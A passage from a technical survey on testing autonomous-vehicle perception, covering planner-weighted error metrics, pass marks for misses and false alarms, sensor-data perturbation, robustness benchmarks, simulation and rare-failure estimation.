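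### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Philion and colleagues took another approach and measured how much a perception error changes the car's plan. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around it. For each moment over roughly the next four seconds, the network assigns a probability to every 30-centimetre square of a grid. They ran it once with the true objects, which gives probabilities P, and once with the detected ones, which gives Q. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the difference over all squares x and future moments:

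PKL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

If the software misses a parked car that doesn't affect the route, P and Q are the same and PKL is zero. Missing a nearby or fast-moving vehicle raises PKL. For one leading detector of the time, the scene with the highest PKL contained a false detection directly in front of the car, which made the planner stop unnecessarily.

The team also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. This is modest support, because some respondents' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task, and nobody compared their judgments with actual crashes.

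PKL depends on the planner that computes it. The grid reached only 60 metres ahead, just short of the 63 metres in the stopping example. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) instead uses the change in the planner's own cost. It describes a case in which a perception error caused extremely abrupt braking even though PKL barely changed.

Newer metrics account for which errors are more dangerous without running a planner. Tanaka and colleagues reject a detection that places an object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away, because the car would then brake too late. They are more lenient when a detection places it too near. They also leave hidden objects out of the score, arguing that these often don't affect the plan. In a test with a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van, that rule would exclude the pedestrian the test is meant to cover. *EPSM* (2025) combines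 errors in detecting objects and lanes, and acknowledges that its metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

These metrics are most useful for comparing software versions and finding the recordings engineers should inspect. A PKL of 1.2 does not convert directly into metres or injuries, so engineers still have to base the pass mark on the hazard.

### Limiting how often a dangerous error may occur

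A stopping calculation shows which gaps are dangerous but not how rare they must be. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with ISCaP, a template for part of a safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. ISCaP connects claims about the vehicle's risk to evidence about its perception through "hazardous misperception patterns", such as a stopped car going undetected for too long.

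Suppose the vehicle's risk budget allows one collision with a stopped car per 100 million kilometres caused by perception errors, and the vehicle approaches a stopped car every 10 kilometres, or 10 million times over that distance. If every dangerous gap leads to a collision, the limit is one dangerous gap per 10 million approaches. If an independent emergency brake prevents nine in ten of those collisions, the limit rises to one per million. The number of trials needed to demonstrate such a rate is a separate statistical question.

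The template separates the vehicle analysis from the perception tests, so a team that replaces its detector can repeat only the tests, unless the car's speed, brakes or planner also change.

A single maximum miss rate may not suit every situation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated perception failures restricted to particular braking states. Some settings produced only serious accidents and others only minor ones, so a limit on total misses would apply equally to failures with very different risks.

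### Limiting false alarms

If a pass mark counts only misses, the easiest way to meet it is to lower the detection threshold. Software that reported an obstacle in every frame would never miss a pedestrian, but the car would brake constantly. Each test therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well.

The team can also derive that limit from a hazard. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, while another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Every second of unnecessary braking closes the gap by 9 metres, so the cars collide if the first car brakes for longer than about 1.7 seconds. Shorter braking can still injure a standing bus passenger or cause a less attentive driver to crash, so the team also needs to limit how often unnecessary braking happens.

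Reducing one kind of error often makes another worse. A team might require a detection in five consecutive frames before the car brakes, which removes brief false alarms. At ten frames per second, this delays the response to a real pedestrian by 0.4 seconds. The delay uses 40% of the one-second allowance, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in that time.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores false detections and missed detections separately. One of its metrics measures the persistent braking that false detections cause, and another measures the hardest braking that a missed detection would later require. Separate scores prevent good results on one type of error from hiding bad results on the other.

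The acceptable balance between missed detections and false alarms depends on the road. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats a missed pedestrian or cyclist as worse than a false alarm. Singh and colleagues argue that high recall alone may be enough in a pedestrian zone, but that a car on a highway also needs high precision because sudden braking is more dangerous there. Testers must measure both errors with the same software, at the threshold the car will use. If no threshold meets both limits, the system fails the test.

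*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies both limits to driving. Its closed-loop simulation test counts how often a car fails to brake when it should and how often it starts braking hard when it doesn't need to. A required braking episode counts as missed only if the car doesn't brake at all, so braking too late isn't counted as a miss. The paper describes its experiment as measuring braking behaviour, not safety. A release test would also measure the car's distance from the pedestrian when it stops, or its speed if it hits her.

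### Models without an object list

For a pure end-to-end model, testers have to score the planned path. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, uses two common measures. The L2 error is the distance between the planned positions and those on the recorded drive, and the collision rate is the share of frames in which the planned path crosses an obstacle, including cones and barriers.

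A model that crashes can have a lower L2 error than one that drives safely. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the recorded driver brakes at once at 6 m/s². After three seconds, the driver has travelled 33 metres. A model that brakes one second later would hit the pedestrian and be at 48 metres, an error of 15 metres. A model that moves safely into an empty lane at constant speed would be at 60 metres, an error of about 27 metres.

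The collision rate would count that crash but can miss other dangerous paths. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows planned paths that leave the drivable area but have a collision rate of zero, because the usual nuScenes measure mainly counts collisions with moving road users. The study adds a separate count of road-boundary crossings.

An end-to-end model needs a driving test even when it produces an object list that can be scored. Liao and colleagues retrained one such model to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate on the benchmark fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its detection score (NDS) also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A pass mark based on NDS would have favoured the version with more collisions.

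For a pure end-to-end model, testers can use the stopping calculation to set a limit on the driving itself. In the dry-road example, the car must begin full braking at least 33 metres before the pedestrian. Testers can run the same simulated scene with and without her, and require the car to stop in the first run and not to brake hard in the second. If the car brakes in both, it may be reacting to something else in the scene, so stopping in time is not evidence that the model detected her.

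## Altering recorded camera and LiDAR data

The cheapest way to test perception against a known condition is to add the condition to an existing recording. Suppose a car has recorded its approach to a pedestrian in clear weather. A tester runs the perception software on the recording and notes the distance at which it first detects her and the longest gap in detection after that. The tester then adds artificial fog to every frame, reruns the software and checks the new distance and gap against the pass mark, such as detection from 63 metres with no gap longer than one second. Any difference between the two runs is due to the fog, since nothing else has changed. One recording can supply dozens of such tests, and a computer can repeat them for every new software version.

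The original labels usually remain valid, which saves a large expense. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, a 2022 toolkit paper, explains that degrading the sensor data doesn't change where the objects were. But if a perturbation moves or resizes an object, the tester has to change its label to match.

### Families of perturbation

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 72 perturbations from earlier research, 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR. Most fall into these families:

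| Family | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random pixel errors, compression artefacts | Random shifts in the position of points |
| Blur and motion | Poor focus, movement during exposure | Smeared points, ghost points from moving objects |
| Weather and light | Fog, rain, snow, smoke, sun glare, darkness | Fog, rain, snow, stray points from strong sunlight |
| Lost data | Blanked-out regions | Missing beams, fewer points, narrower field of view |
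| Geometric distortion | Warped images | Sheared, rescaled or rotated objects |
| Colour and pattern | False colour, zigzag lines | None |

Some perturbations take only a line or two of code. In *Robo3D*, a LiDAR benchmark, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) imitate dust and insects on the sensor by deleting whole beams, and vehicles with dark paint by deleting 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on each vehicle. Simulating weather takes more physics. Their snow model scatters flakes at random in the path of each beam and calculates which ones block it. For a wet road, they calculate how much a film of water 0.2 to 1.2 millimetres deep weakens the echo, and delete ground points whose echo falls below the sensor's noise level.

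A team should choose which perturbations to run based on its list of failure modes. Drawing zigzag lines across an image may show that a model is fragile, but the lines don't correspond to anything the car will encounter on the road.

### A worked example with fog

Lambertenghi and colleagues needed a fog model fast enough to run in a moving car, so they delete LiDAR points at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

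P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the density of the fog. This is the Beer–Lambert law, the same exponential decay as in the smoke entry. With α = 0.02 per metre, the model gives:

| Distance | 10 m | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points that survive | 82% | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Suppose a pedestrian returns 20 points at 50 metres in clear air, and 5 at 100 metres because the beams spread out. Simulated fog leaves about 7 points at 50 metres and, on average, fewer than one at 100 metres. At 100 metres, the pedestrian has no points in 48% of frames. The model also adds false echoes close to the car to imitate light that the droplets scatter back.

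The model includes the loss in one direction only. If α is the fog's real attenuation, as σ was for smoke, 0.02 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres. At that attenuation, a pulse keeps 14% of its energy over the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and 2% if the object is 100 metres away. Kong and colleagues use the two-way loss. They then compare the object's weakened echo with the fog's echo, and if the fog's is stronger, they replace the object's point with a fog point.

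Random deletion also thins every object equally. In real fog, a reflective sign may still register with 2% of its usual energy, while a dark coat disappears. Random deletion can therefore underestimate how long detection gaps last. Under random deletion, the chance that the pedestrian at 100 metres has no points for ten frames in a row, or one second, is about 1 in 1,400. But in real fog, if her coat returns too little light to register in one frame, it will probably return too little in the next, and the gap may last until the car is much closer. A test using random deletion would then pass software that loses her for several seconds in real fog.

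### Severity levels without units

Most collections grade each perturbation from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 5. These levels are convenient for comparing two detectors, but they seldom correspond to physical weather measurements. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that the five levels in two widely used benchmarks are not calibrated to quantities such as snowfall or visibility.

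Even a severity scale with physical parameters can be inconsistent. In Robo3D, the fog level controls only how strongly the fog scatters light back. Robo3D draws the attenuation coefficient at random from six values between 0 and 0.06 per metre, whatever the level. A "heavy" frame can therefore have no attenuation, while a "light" one can have a visibility of about 50 metres. For motion blur, Robo3D shifts the points by random offsets. The standard deviation of these offsets is 4 to 10 centimetres on the KITTI dataset and 20 to 40 centimetres on nuScenes, so the heaviest blur on KITTI is half the lightest on nuScenes.

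A team can calibrate its own scale by recording fixed targets in clear air and in measured fog, counting the LiDAR points that remain at each distance, and adjusting the perturbation until the artificial fog gives the same counts. In outdoor trials, Smith and colleagues collected the kind of data this requires.

The tester can then raise α gradually to find where the software stops meeting its pass mark. At 63 metres, the pedestrian in the example returns about 13 points in clear air. If the detector needs five, the simple model predicts it will start to miss her when α exceeds about 0.015 per metre. Once the team knows what visibility that value corresponds to, it can write the limit into the operating domain.

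### Testing without labels

Labels are expensive, but metamorphic testing can use the recordings without labels, which make up most of a fleet's data. Adigun (2022) explains in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* that the method checks a relation between pairs of inputs and outputs, which helps when the correct output for a single input is hard to determine. For example, the software must still detect a car ten metres away when moderate fog is added to a recording. The tester can check this without labelling any cars, by confirming that every car the software found within ten metres in the original recording is also found in the foggy copy.

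The relation must specify how much change is acceptable. It might require the detector to report the same type of object within half a metre of its earlier position, with no more than two missed frames in a row. It also needs a range limit. With α = 0.02, 82% of the points survive at ten metres, so a detector should still find the car, but at 100 metres a real sensor might lose it too.

*CooTest*, a 2024 paper on testing cooperative perception, describes MetaOD, which tests a different relation by inserting extra objects into camera images and checking whether the detector's results stay consistent. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes MetaLiDAR, which inserts, removes or transforms objects in LiDAR data. It also reports that when Zhou and Sun added a few random LiDAR points outside the region that mattered for driving, the system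 overlooked obstacles near the car. This counts as a failure even without a label, because stray points elsewhere should never hide an obstacle. For end-to-end models, tools such as DeepRoad generate the same drive in different weather and look for inconsistent steering.

Metamorphic tests can't detect an error that occurs in both the original and the altered recording. If the software misses a pedestrian in the clear recording and again in the fog, the test passes. A team therefore still needs some labelled recordings. Somebody also has to inspect a sample of the failed tests, since a badly inserted object can make a test fail even if the software is sound.

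### How benchmarks score robustness

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed set of perturbations to a public dataset and reduce the results to a single score. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) set the pattern for camera images, with 15 corruptions at five levels each. If P is the detector's score for one corruption and level, mPC is the mean of P over all of them, and the relative performance under corruption is

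rPC = mPC / P_clean

Kong and colleagues calculate the same ratio for each corruption separately and call it the resilience rate. Relative corruption error (RCE) expresses the loss instead:

RCE = (P_clean − mPC) / P_clean

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a detector with an mAP of 74.9 on clean data and an average of 68.5 on corrupted data. The detector retains 91.45% of its clean-data score, so its relative corruption error (RCE) is 8.55%.

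Kong and colleagues' main score compares a detector with a baseline. For one corruption, with accuracies A between 0 and 1 at three levels,

CE = Σ(1 − A) / Σ(1 − A_baseline)

A detector that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 where the baseline scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has a corruption error of 1.5/1.8, or 83%. Lower is better, and mCE is the average over all eight corruptions. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) instead defines "corruption error" as the drop in accuracy. Its benchmark also counts false detections, wrong classifications and misses separately, which is closer to what is needed to set a pass mark.

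Comparing detectors by the percentage of their score they retain under corruption can favour the worse one. A detector whose score falls from 40 to 38 in fog retains 95%, while one that falls from 70 to 63 retains 90% but is still far better in fog. Averaging these percentages across corruptions hides even more, since a detector that retains 95% of its score under 19 corruptions and 20% under the twentieth still averages 91%.

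### Recent results on nuScenes-C and RoboBEV

Benchmarks with the same name can use different corruptions. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which were made by applying a set of 27 corruptions to three datasets. Robo3D has its own KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, with eight corruptions. Other suites cover cameras (RoboBEV) or LiDAR and cameras together, such as *MultiCorrupt* (2024). In October 2026, *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) introduced another suite, which corrupts all six nuScenes cameras at once.

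Song and colleagues report these mAP values on the 27-corruption version of nuScenes-C, averaged over five severity levels:

| Detector | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.65 | 5.73 | 24.97 | 32.76 | 41.68 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 59.28 | 55.90 | 56.08 | 43.78 | 54.20 |
| RoboDistill L (both) | 70.52 | 69.00 | 68.77 | 68.00 | 68.55 |

BEVFormer's score in snow is 14% of its clean score. CenterPoint handles snow, but its score falls to 11.02 when the LiDAR data is wrongly corrected for the car's own motion, a corruption not included in the table. BEVFormer scores slightly higher with artificial sunlight than on clean data. Low sun can blind a real camera, so the artificial sunlight is probably too mild or in the wrong part of the image to test for that failure.

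The score of RoboDistill, the team's own detector, hardly drops in any of the four conditions, but the team had pretrained its image network on the same corruption types. On KITTI-C, this pretraining raised the detector's score in rain from 56.76 to 86.81. The pretraining data also included ordinary driving images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the test corruptions. The 2019 benchmark didn't allow such training because the benchmark was meant to measure robustness to corruptions that weren't in a model's training data.

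*RayD3D* (2026) tests its method on models trained on clean data and on models trained on all eight RoboBEV corruptions. When BEVDet, a camera detector, was trained on the corruptions, the method raised its mean resilience rate from 75.8% to 80.9%. In low light, the improved detector kept only 61.8% of its clean score, even though its training had included that corruption.

Training a car's software on artificial fog is acceptable. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on perturbed data made their driving model more robust to rain and glare. But the software may have learned the peculiarities of the artificial fog, so developers then need to test it with a different fog model or, preferably, recordings of real fog.

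### What artificial weather leaves out

Adding snow to a recording from a clear day changes only the sensor data. The road remains dry, pedestrians carry no umbrellas, and other cars drive at their fair-weather speed. Most suites corrupt one sensor at a time, but severe weather can affect cameras and LiDAR together, as *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out. Robo3D also leaves out combinations of corruptions, such as fog on a wet road.

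Like other model-level tests, altering recorded data doesn't measure how the car drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that perturbations with little effect on a model's performance on recorded data could still make a real car leave its lane, so a good score at this level is weak evidence that the car will drive well.

### The NIST sensitivity study

In February 2026, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They rendered whole scenes in the driving simulator CARLA instead of altering recordings, which let them combine weather, darkness and objects that hide part of the view. In their test, a simulated car approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) while five image detectors look for the sign: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two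 versions of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. To pass, their average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stay above 0.75 from then on.

The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction at three levels each. Combined with four degrees of obstruction, these gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather, more obstructions and altered signs. Fog and a low sun degraded performance the most. The lowest sun position in the first set was 10° below the horizon, so much of the "low sun" effect is darkness rather than glare.

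Obstruction could cause a failure even in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. In rain at night, with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 three metres later. The five detectors often differed widely when they performed badly, but they differed little when all of them missed the sign, so agreement between models does not prove that the road is clear.

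The pass mark is too lenient for the rain scenarios because the researchers kept the dry-road distance throughout, although their formula gives 50.72 metres on wet asphalt, about twice as far. Fog density is a percentage in CARLA's settings, with no stated visibility. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and keeps images sharp at speeds where a real camera would blur them. Because none of the five detectors was specialised for driving, the results are better evidence of which conditions to test than of how any particular car would perform.

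Two drives with a real car produced similar failures when a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, the detectors' confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and it did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres from the sign. At 10 mph, they were confident from 28 metres, but at about 10 metres their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 before it recovered. A human was driving both times, so nobody knows whether an automated car would have stopped braking during that drop.

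## Simulating difficult scenes and searching them for failures

In the NIST stop-sign tests, the simulated car approached at a constant speed regardless of the detectors' output. In a closed-loop simulation, a late detection makes the car brake late, so the tester can see whether it still stops in time. Testers can also simulate scenes that no fleet has recorded, such as a firefighter standing behind smoke in an open lane, and repeat them with one detail changed.

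If simulated conditions are milder than real ones, a car can pass tests that it would fail on the road. If the simulator distorts the scene, the car can fail tests that it would pass in reality, leading engineers to look for faults that don't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality.

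### Game engines, reconstructions and world models

Game-engine simulators such as CARLA draw a scene from 3D models of roads, vehicles and people. The tester sets the position of every object, so the correct labels are known without manual annotation. However, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) argue in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that rendered images differ so much from real ones that a failure in simulation may not correspond to any failure on the road.

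Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the images they produce match the recorded ones. The tester can then make the simulated car brake earlier than the recorded driver did and see the street from its new position. But the recording doesn't include surfaces the camera didn't capture, so the images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that participants also described difficulties with materials, reflections and deformation. Reconstructions may therefore be unreliable for testing how perception handles glare on a wet road.

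A generative world model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that produces the sensor data itself. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce LiDAR data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through driving commands, the layout of the road and its users, or a written prompt. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo claims the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting fails, but published no measurements to support this.

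One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. Waymo announced the model behind it on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Ten weeks later, a Waymo car drove into deep water in San Antonio. Waymo hasn't published how its software behaved in the simulated flood, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used such scenes as tests. The entry for flooding also needs a known water depth, which a written prompt doesn't set, so a convincing picture of a flood would not be enough.

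| Simulator | Useful for testing | Weak evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | How timing, positions and obstructions affect the driving | How a detector copes with real light, weather and materials |
| Neural reconstruction | How the car behaves on a real street if it brakes or steers a little differently | Views far from the recorded path, and changed reflections |
| World model | Whether a scene that nobody has recorded provokes a plainly wrong response | The smoke density or water depth at which the response goes wrong |

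Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* judged a simulator by whether it suited its purpose. One good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

### Replacing the images with a model of the errors

A planner doesn't need images, only a list of objects. A perception error model takes the true list from the simulator, adds mistakes like those of the real software, and passes the result to the planner. If W is the true list and E the error, then

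PEM(W) ≈ W + E

The simulation skips the rendering and the detector, so it runs much faster. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models in three steps:

1. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the sensor recordings of nuScenes and compared its list of objects with the labels.
2. They divided the area around the car into cells 10 metres deep and 30° wide, and sorted the objects in each cell into four groups by how much of the object was visible.
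3. For each group, they estimated how often Apollo lost an object it had been detecting, how often it found a missed object again, and how large its errors in distance and angle were. Cells with few objects borrowed from their neighbours.

The separate rates at which a detector loses and finds objects determine how long gaps in detection last. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, only one gap in a billion lasts ten frames or more. But if the detector has only a 20% chance per frame of finding her again after losing her, about one gap in seven lasts that long.

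The team then ran Apollo in simulation 500 times in each of three scenarios, with error models for a camera, for LiDAR, and for both together. With the camera model, the car detected a jaywalking pedestrian about as often as with the other two, but it could not respond safely because the position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Behind a slow vehicle, the camera version drove safely in 38.4% of runs. All three versions were safer when the slow vehicle and the pedestrian were in the same scene, because the car drove more slowly, which shows that a scene that looks harder can be an easier test.

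These models contain only errors that somebody has measured. Piazzoni and colleagues did not model false detections, and a model can reproduce the errors fog causes only if the recordings include fog. An error model therefore can't reveal how smoke affects a detector, but it can show how the planner responds to known errors. Proper validation would also require driving a real car to check that it behaves like the simulated one. An easier check is to compare the size and distribution of the simulated and real errors.

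### Choosing the next test

If testers drew scenes at random, most runs would end harmlessly. A Stanford overview of the field distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews algorithms for these tasks. The algorithms treat the system under test as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs.

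A parameter sweep runs every combination of a few chosen values, as the NIST team did with its 972 scenarios. It shows clearly where the car fails, but it becomes impractical as parameters are added. With ten values each, three parameters take 1,000 runs and six take a million.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next run. It fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome for untested settings, with a margin of uncertainty. Suppose a team varies smoke density and speed. After ten runs, the model predicts that the car will stop 8 metres short of a hidden firefighter at 30 km/h, give or take 1 metre, and 1 metre short at 45 km/h, give or take 4. The algorithm picks 45 km/h, where a collision is plausible, and updates the model with the result. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues,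 2023) uses the same kind of model both to find failures and to estimate their probability.

Some failures depend on a sequence of events, which a few fixed settings can't describe. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for these sequences. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, and it earns a reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are likely to occur. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to LiDAR data from real drives, adding simulated bad weather. Their method found likely failures in tracking and in predicting other road users' paths, and it needed smaller disturbances than the methods they compared it with.

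### A search for the most harmful perception errors

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) asked how well perception can score on quality metrics while still causing a crash. They tested one planner in three CARLA scenarios and another in two. Before the tests, they modeled the errors of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, and tuned the driving system until 100 random samples from the error model caused no collision in any scenario.

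The search adds errors to the true list of objects and reruns the drive. It has three steps:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole run, and repeat this for each vehicle in turn. Keep the vehicles whose absence causes a collision.
2. For each of these, find the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision. The algorithm first moves the start of the gap later and then the end earlier, halving the range each time. Seven runs are enough to locate the start within a tenth of a second in a ten-second drive.
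3. Make random changes that turn some misses back into detections, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep a change if it raises the perception score and the car still crashes.

The team ran the last step with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), and again with a version called NDS-t, which also penalises the longest unbroken run of misses. The NDS-t search gave these results:

| Scenario | Misses after step 2 | Misses after step 3 | Average position error | NDS-t (1 is perfect) |
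|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car at constant speed | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes a stationary one | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a stationary car with oncoming traffic | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

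In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. The errors clustered when the car was close to another vehicle, and some shifted that vehicle's apparent position over successive frames in ways that misled the tracker. Most of the error sequences from the search scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's real results on nuScenes, so they would have met a pass mark based on such a score.

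The search is a good way to find weaknesses in a planner, but it doesn't show how often these crashes would happen on the road. The error model rated the crash sequences as fairly likely, in the 95th to 99th percentile of its ratings for real data. But random changes to a sequence soon removed the crash, so each dangerous sequence is surrounded by harmless ones. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all dangerous sequences, and they point out that nobody can show it is acceptably low. The 100 crash-free samples rule out only crash rates above about 3% per run. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so they could not react to the car.

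### Weighting a rare failure back to its true rate

Importance sampling does give a rate. The tester makes errors far more common than they really are, so that crashes happen often, and then gives each crash a weight that corrects for the exaggeration:

weight = probability of the run with the real error rate / probability of the run with the raised error rate

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if its software misses her in at least four of the last five frames in which braking would still help. If the software has a 2% chance of missing her in each frame, independently of the other frames, the crash rate is 7.9 in 10 million, so random simulation would produce about one crash in 1.3 million runs.

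The tester raises the miss rate to 50%. Any particular sequence of five frames now has a probability of 1/32. With the real miss rate, a particular sequence with four misses has a probability of 0.02⁴ × 0.98, or 1.57 × 10⁻⁷. The weight is the second number divided by the first. In 1,000 runs, the tester can expect:

| Misses in five frames | Crashes | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 156 | 5.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.83 × 10⁻⁴ |
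| 5 | 31 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 × 10⁻⁴ |

The totals add up to 7.86 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimate of the true rate, 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a random error of about 7%. Plain simulation would need about 240 million runs to match that precision.

The same method of making misses more common and then reweighting the runs fails in a longer drive. Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car following another at 70 km/h until the car in front brakes suddenly. Their error model imitated a camera detector trained on the KITTI dataset, and each run had 100 time steps. When they lowered the detection rate to 50% throughout, 77 of 100 runs ended in a crash, but the estimated crash rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The simulated detector missed the car in about half of all frames, mostly at distances where a miss does no harm, but every miss reduced the run's weight in the estimate.

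They therefore trained a sampler to concentrate missed detections where they are most likely to cause a crash. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out those that came closest to a crash, makes such runs more likely, and repeats. After ten rounds of 100 runs, the sampler left the chance of detection almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it only as the cars came dangerously close. With these changes, 52 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. By comparison, 10,000 plain simulations had produced no crashes.

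The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is an unreliable guide to the risk of a real car. Its standard error is three-quarters as large as the estimate itself, and nobody can run enough plain simulations to check it. The error model also treats misses as independent given the obstacle's type, position and visibility. Long runs of misses, such as those from glare, could make the true rate many orders of magnitude higher. Importance sampling corrects for the errors that the tester exaggerated, but it can't correct a wrong error model.

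### Checking the simulator against real scenes

To validate a simulator for perception, a team drives a real scene, rebuilds it in the simulator with the same positions and movements, and runs the same software on both. It then compares the errors, which for a pedestrian include the distance at first detection, the longest gap in detection and the error in position. The team has to compare each real run with its simulated copy. Suppose the software detects the pedestrian too late in 10 of 100 real approaches and in 10 of the 100 simulated copies. The totals match, but if only one approach fails in both, the overlap is no better than chance, and the simulator has not reproduced the cause of the failures.

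Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared matched real and simulated results. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. With only one kind, it is hard to tell whether a visible difference between real and simulated images changes the result of a test.

The gap between simulated and real sensor input can be large, particularly for cameras. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that purely simulated camera input matched real input poorly and that the mismatch contributed to driving failures. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, came closer to real input for both camera and LiDAR. Typical distances in these tests were 40 to 120 centimetres, so the size of the gap may not carry over to full-size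 cars.

Some of the difference may come from the sensors rather than from simulation itself. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, compares the camera detector BEVFormer on simulated data and on real data from nuScenes. It attributes the loss of performance mainly to differences in the sensor data, and less to differences in the surroundings. Similar losses occur between two real datasets if the cars carry different sensors. A team should therefore match the simulated sensors to those on its own car before attributing the loss to the simulator.

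A steering model might output the same angle for a real image and its synthetic counterpart but rely on the lane edges in one and on an artefact in the sky in the other. The outputs may then differ when the scene changes. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested for this with 96 real images and synthetic counterparts from ten image generators. For each image, they looked for a small change in the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels indicate which parts of the image the model relied on.

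The team made 2,880 comparisons across three perception models. In 426 of them, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but poorly on whether the model had relied on the same parts of the image. That share depends on the team's cut-offs. On two further scenes, agreement in output barely correlated with agreement in the parts the model relied on. Some of this may be noise in the method, because two ways of finding the important pixels gave consistent results for only one of the three models. The study is a good reason to check what the software responds to, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable pass mark for a simulator.

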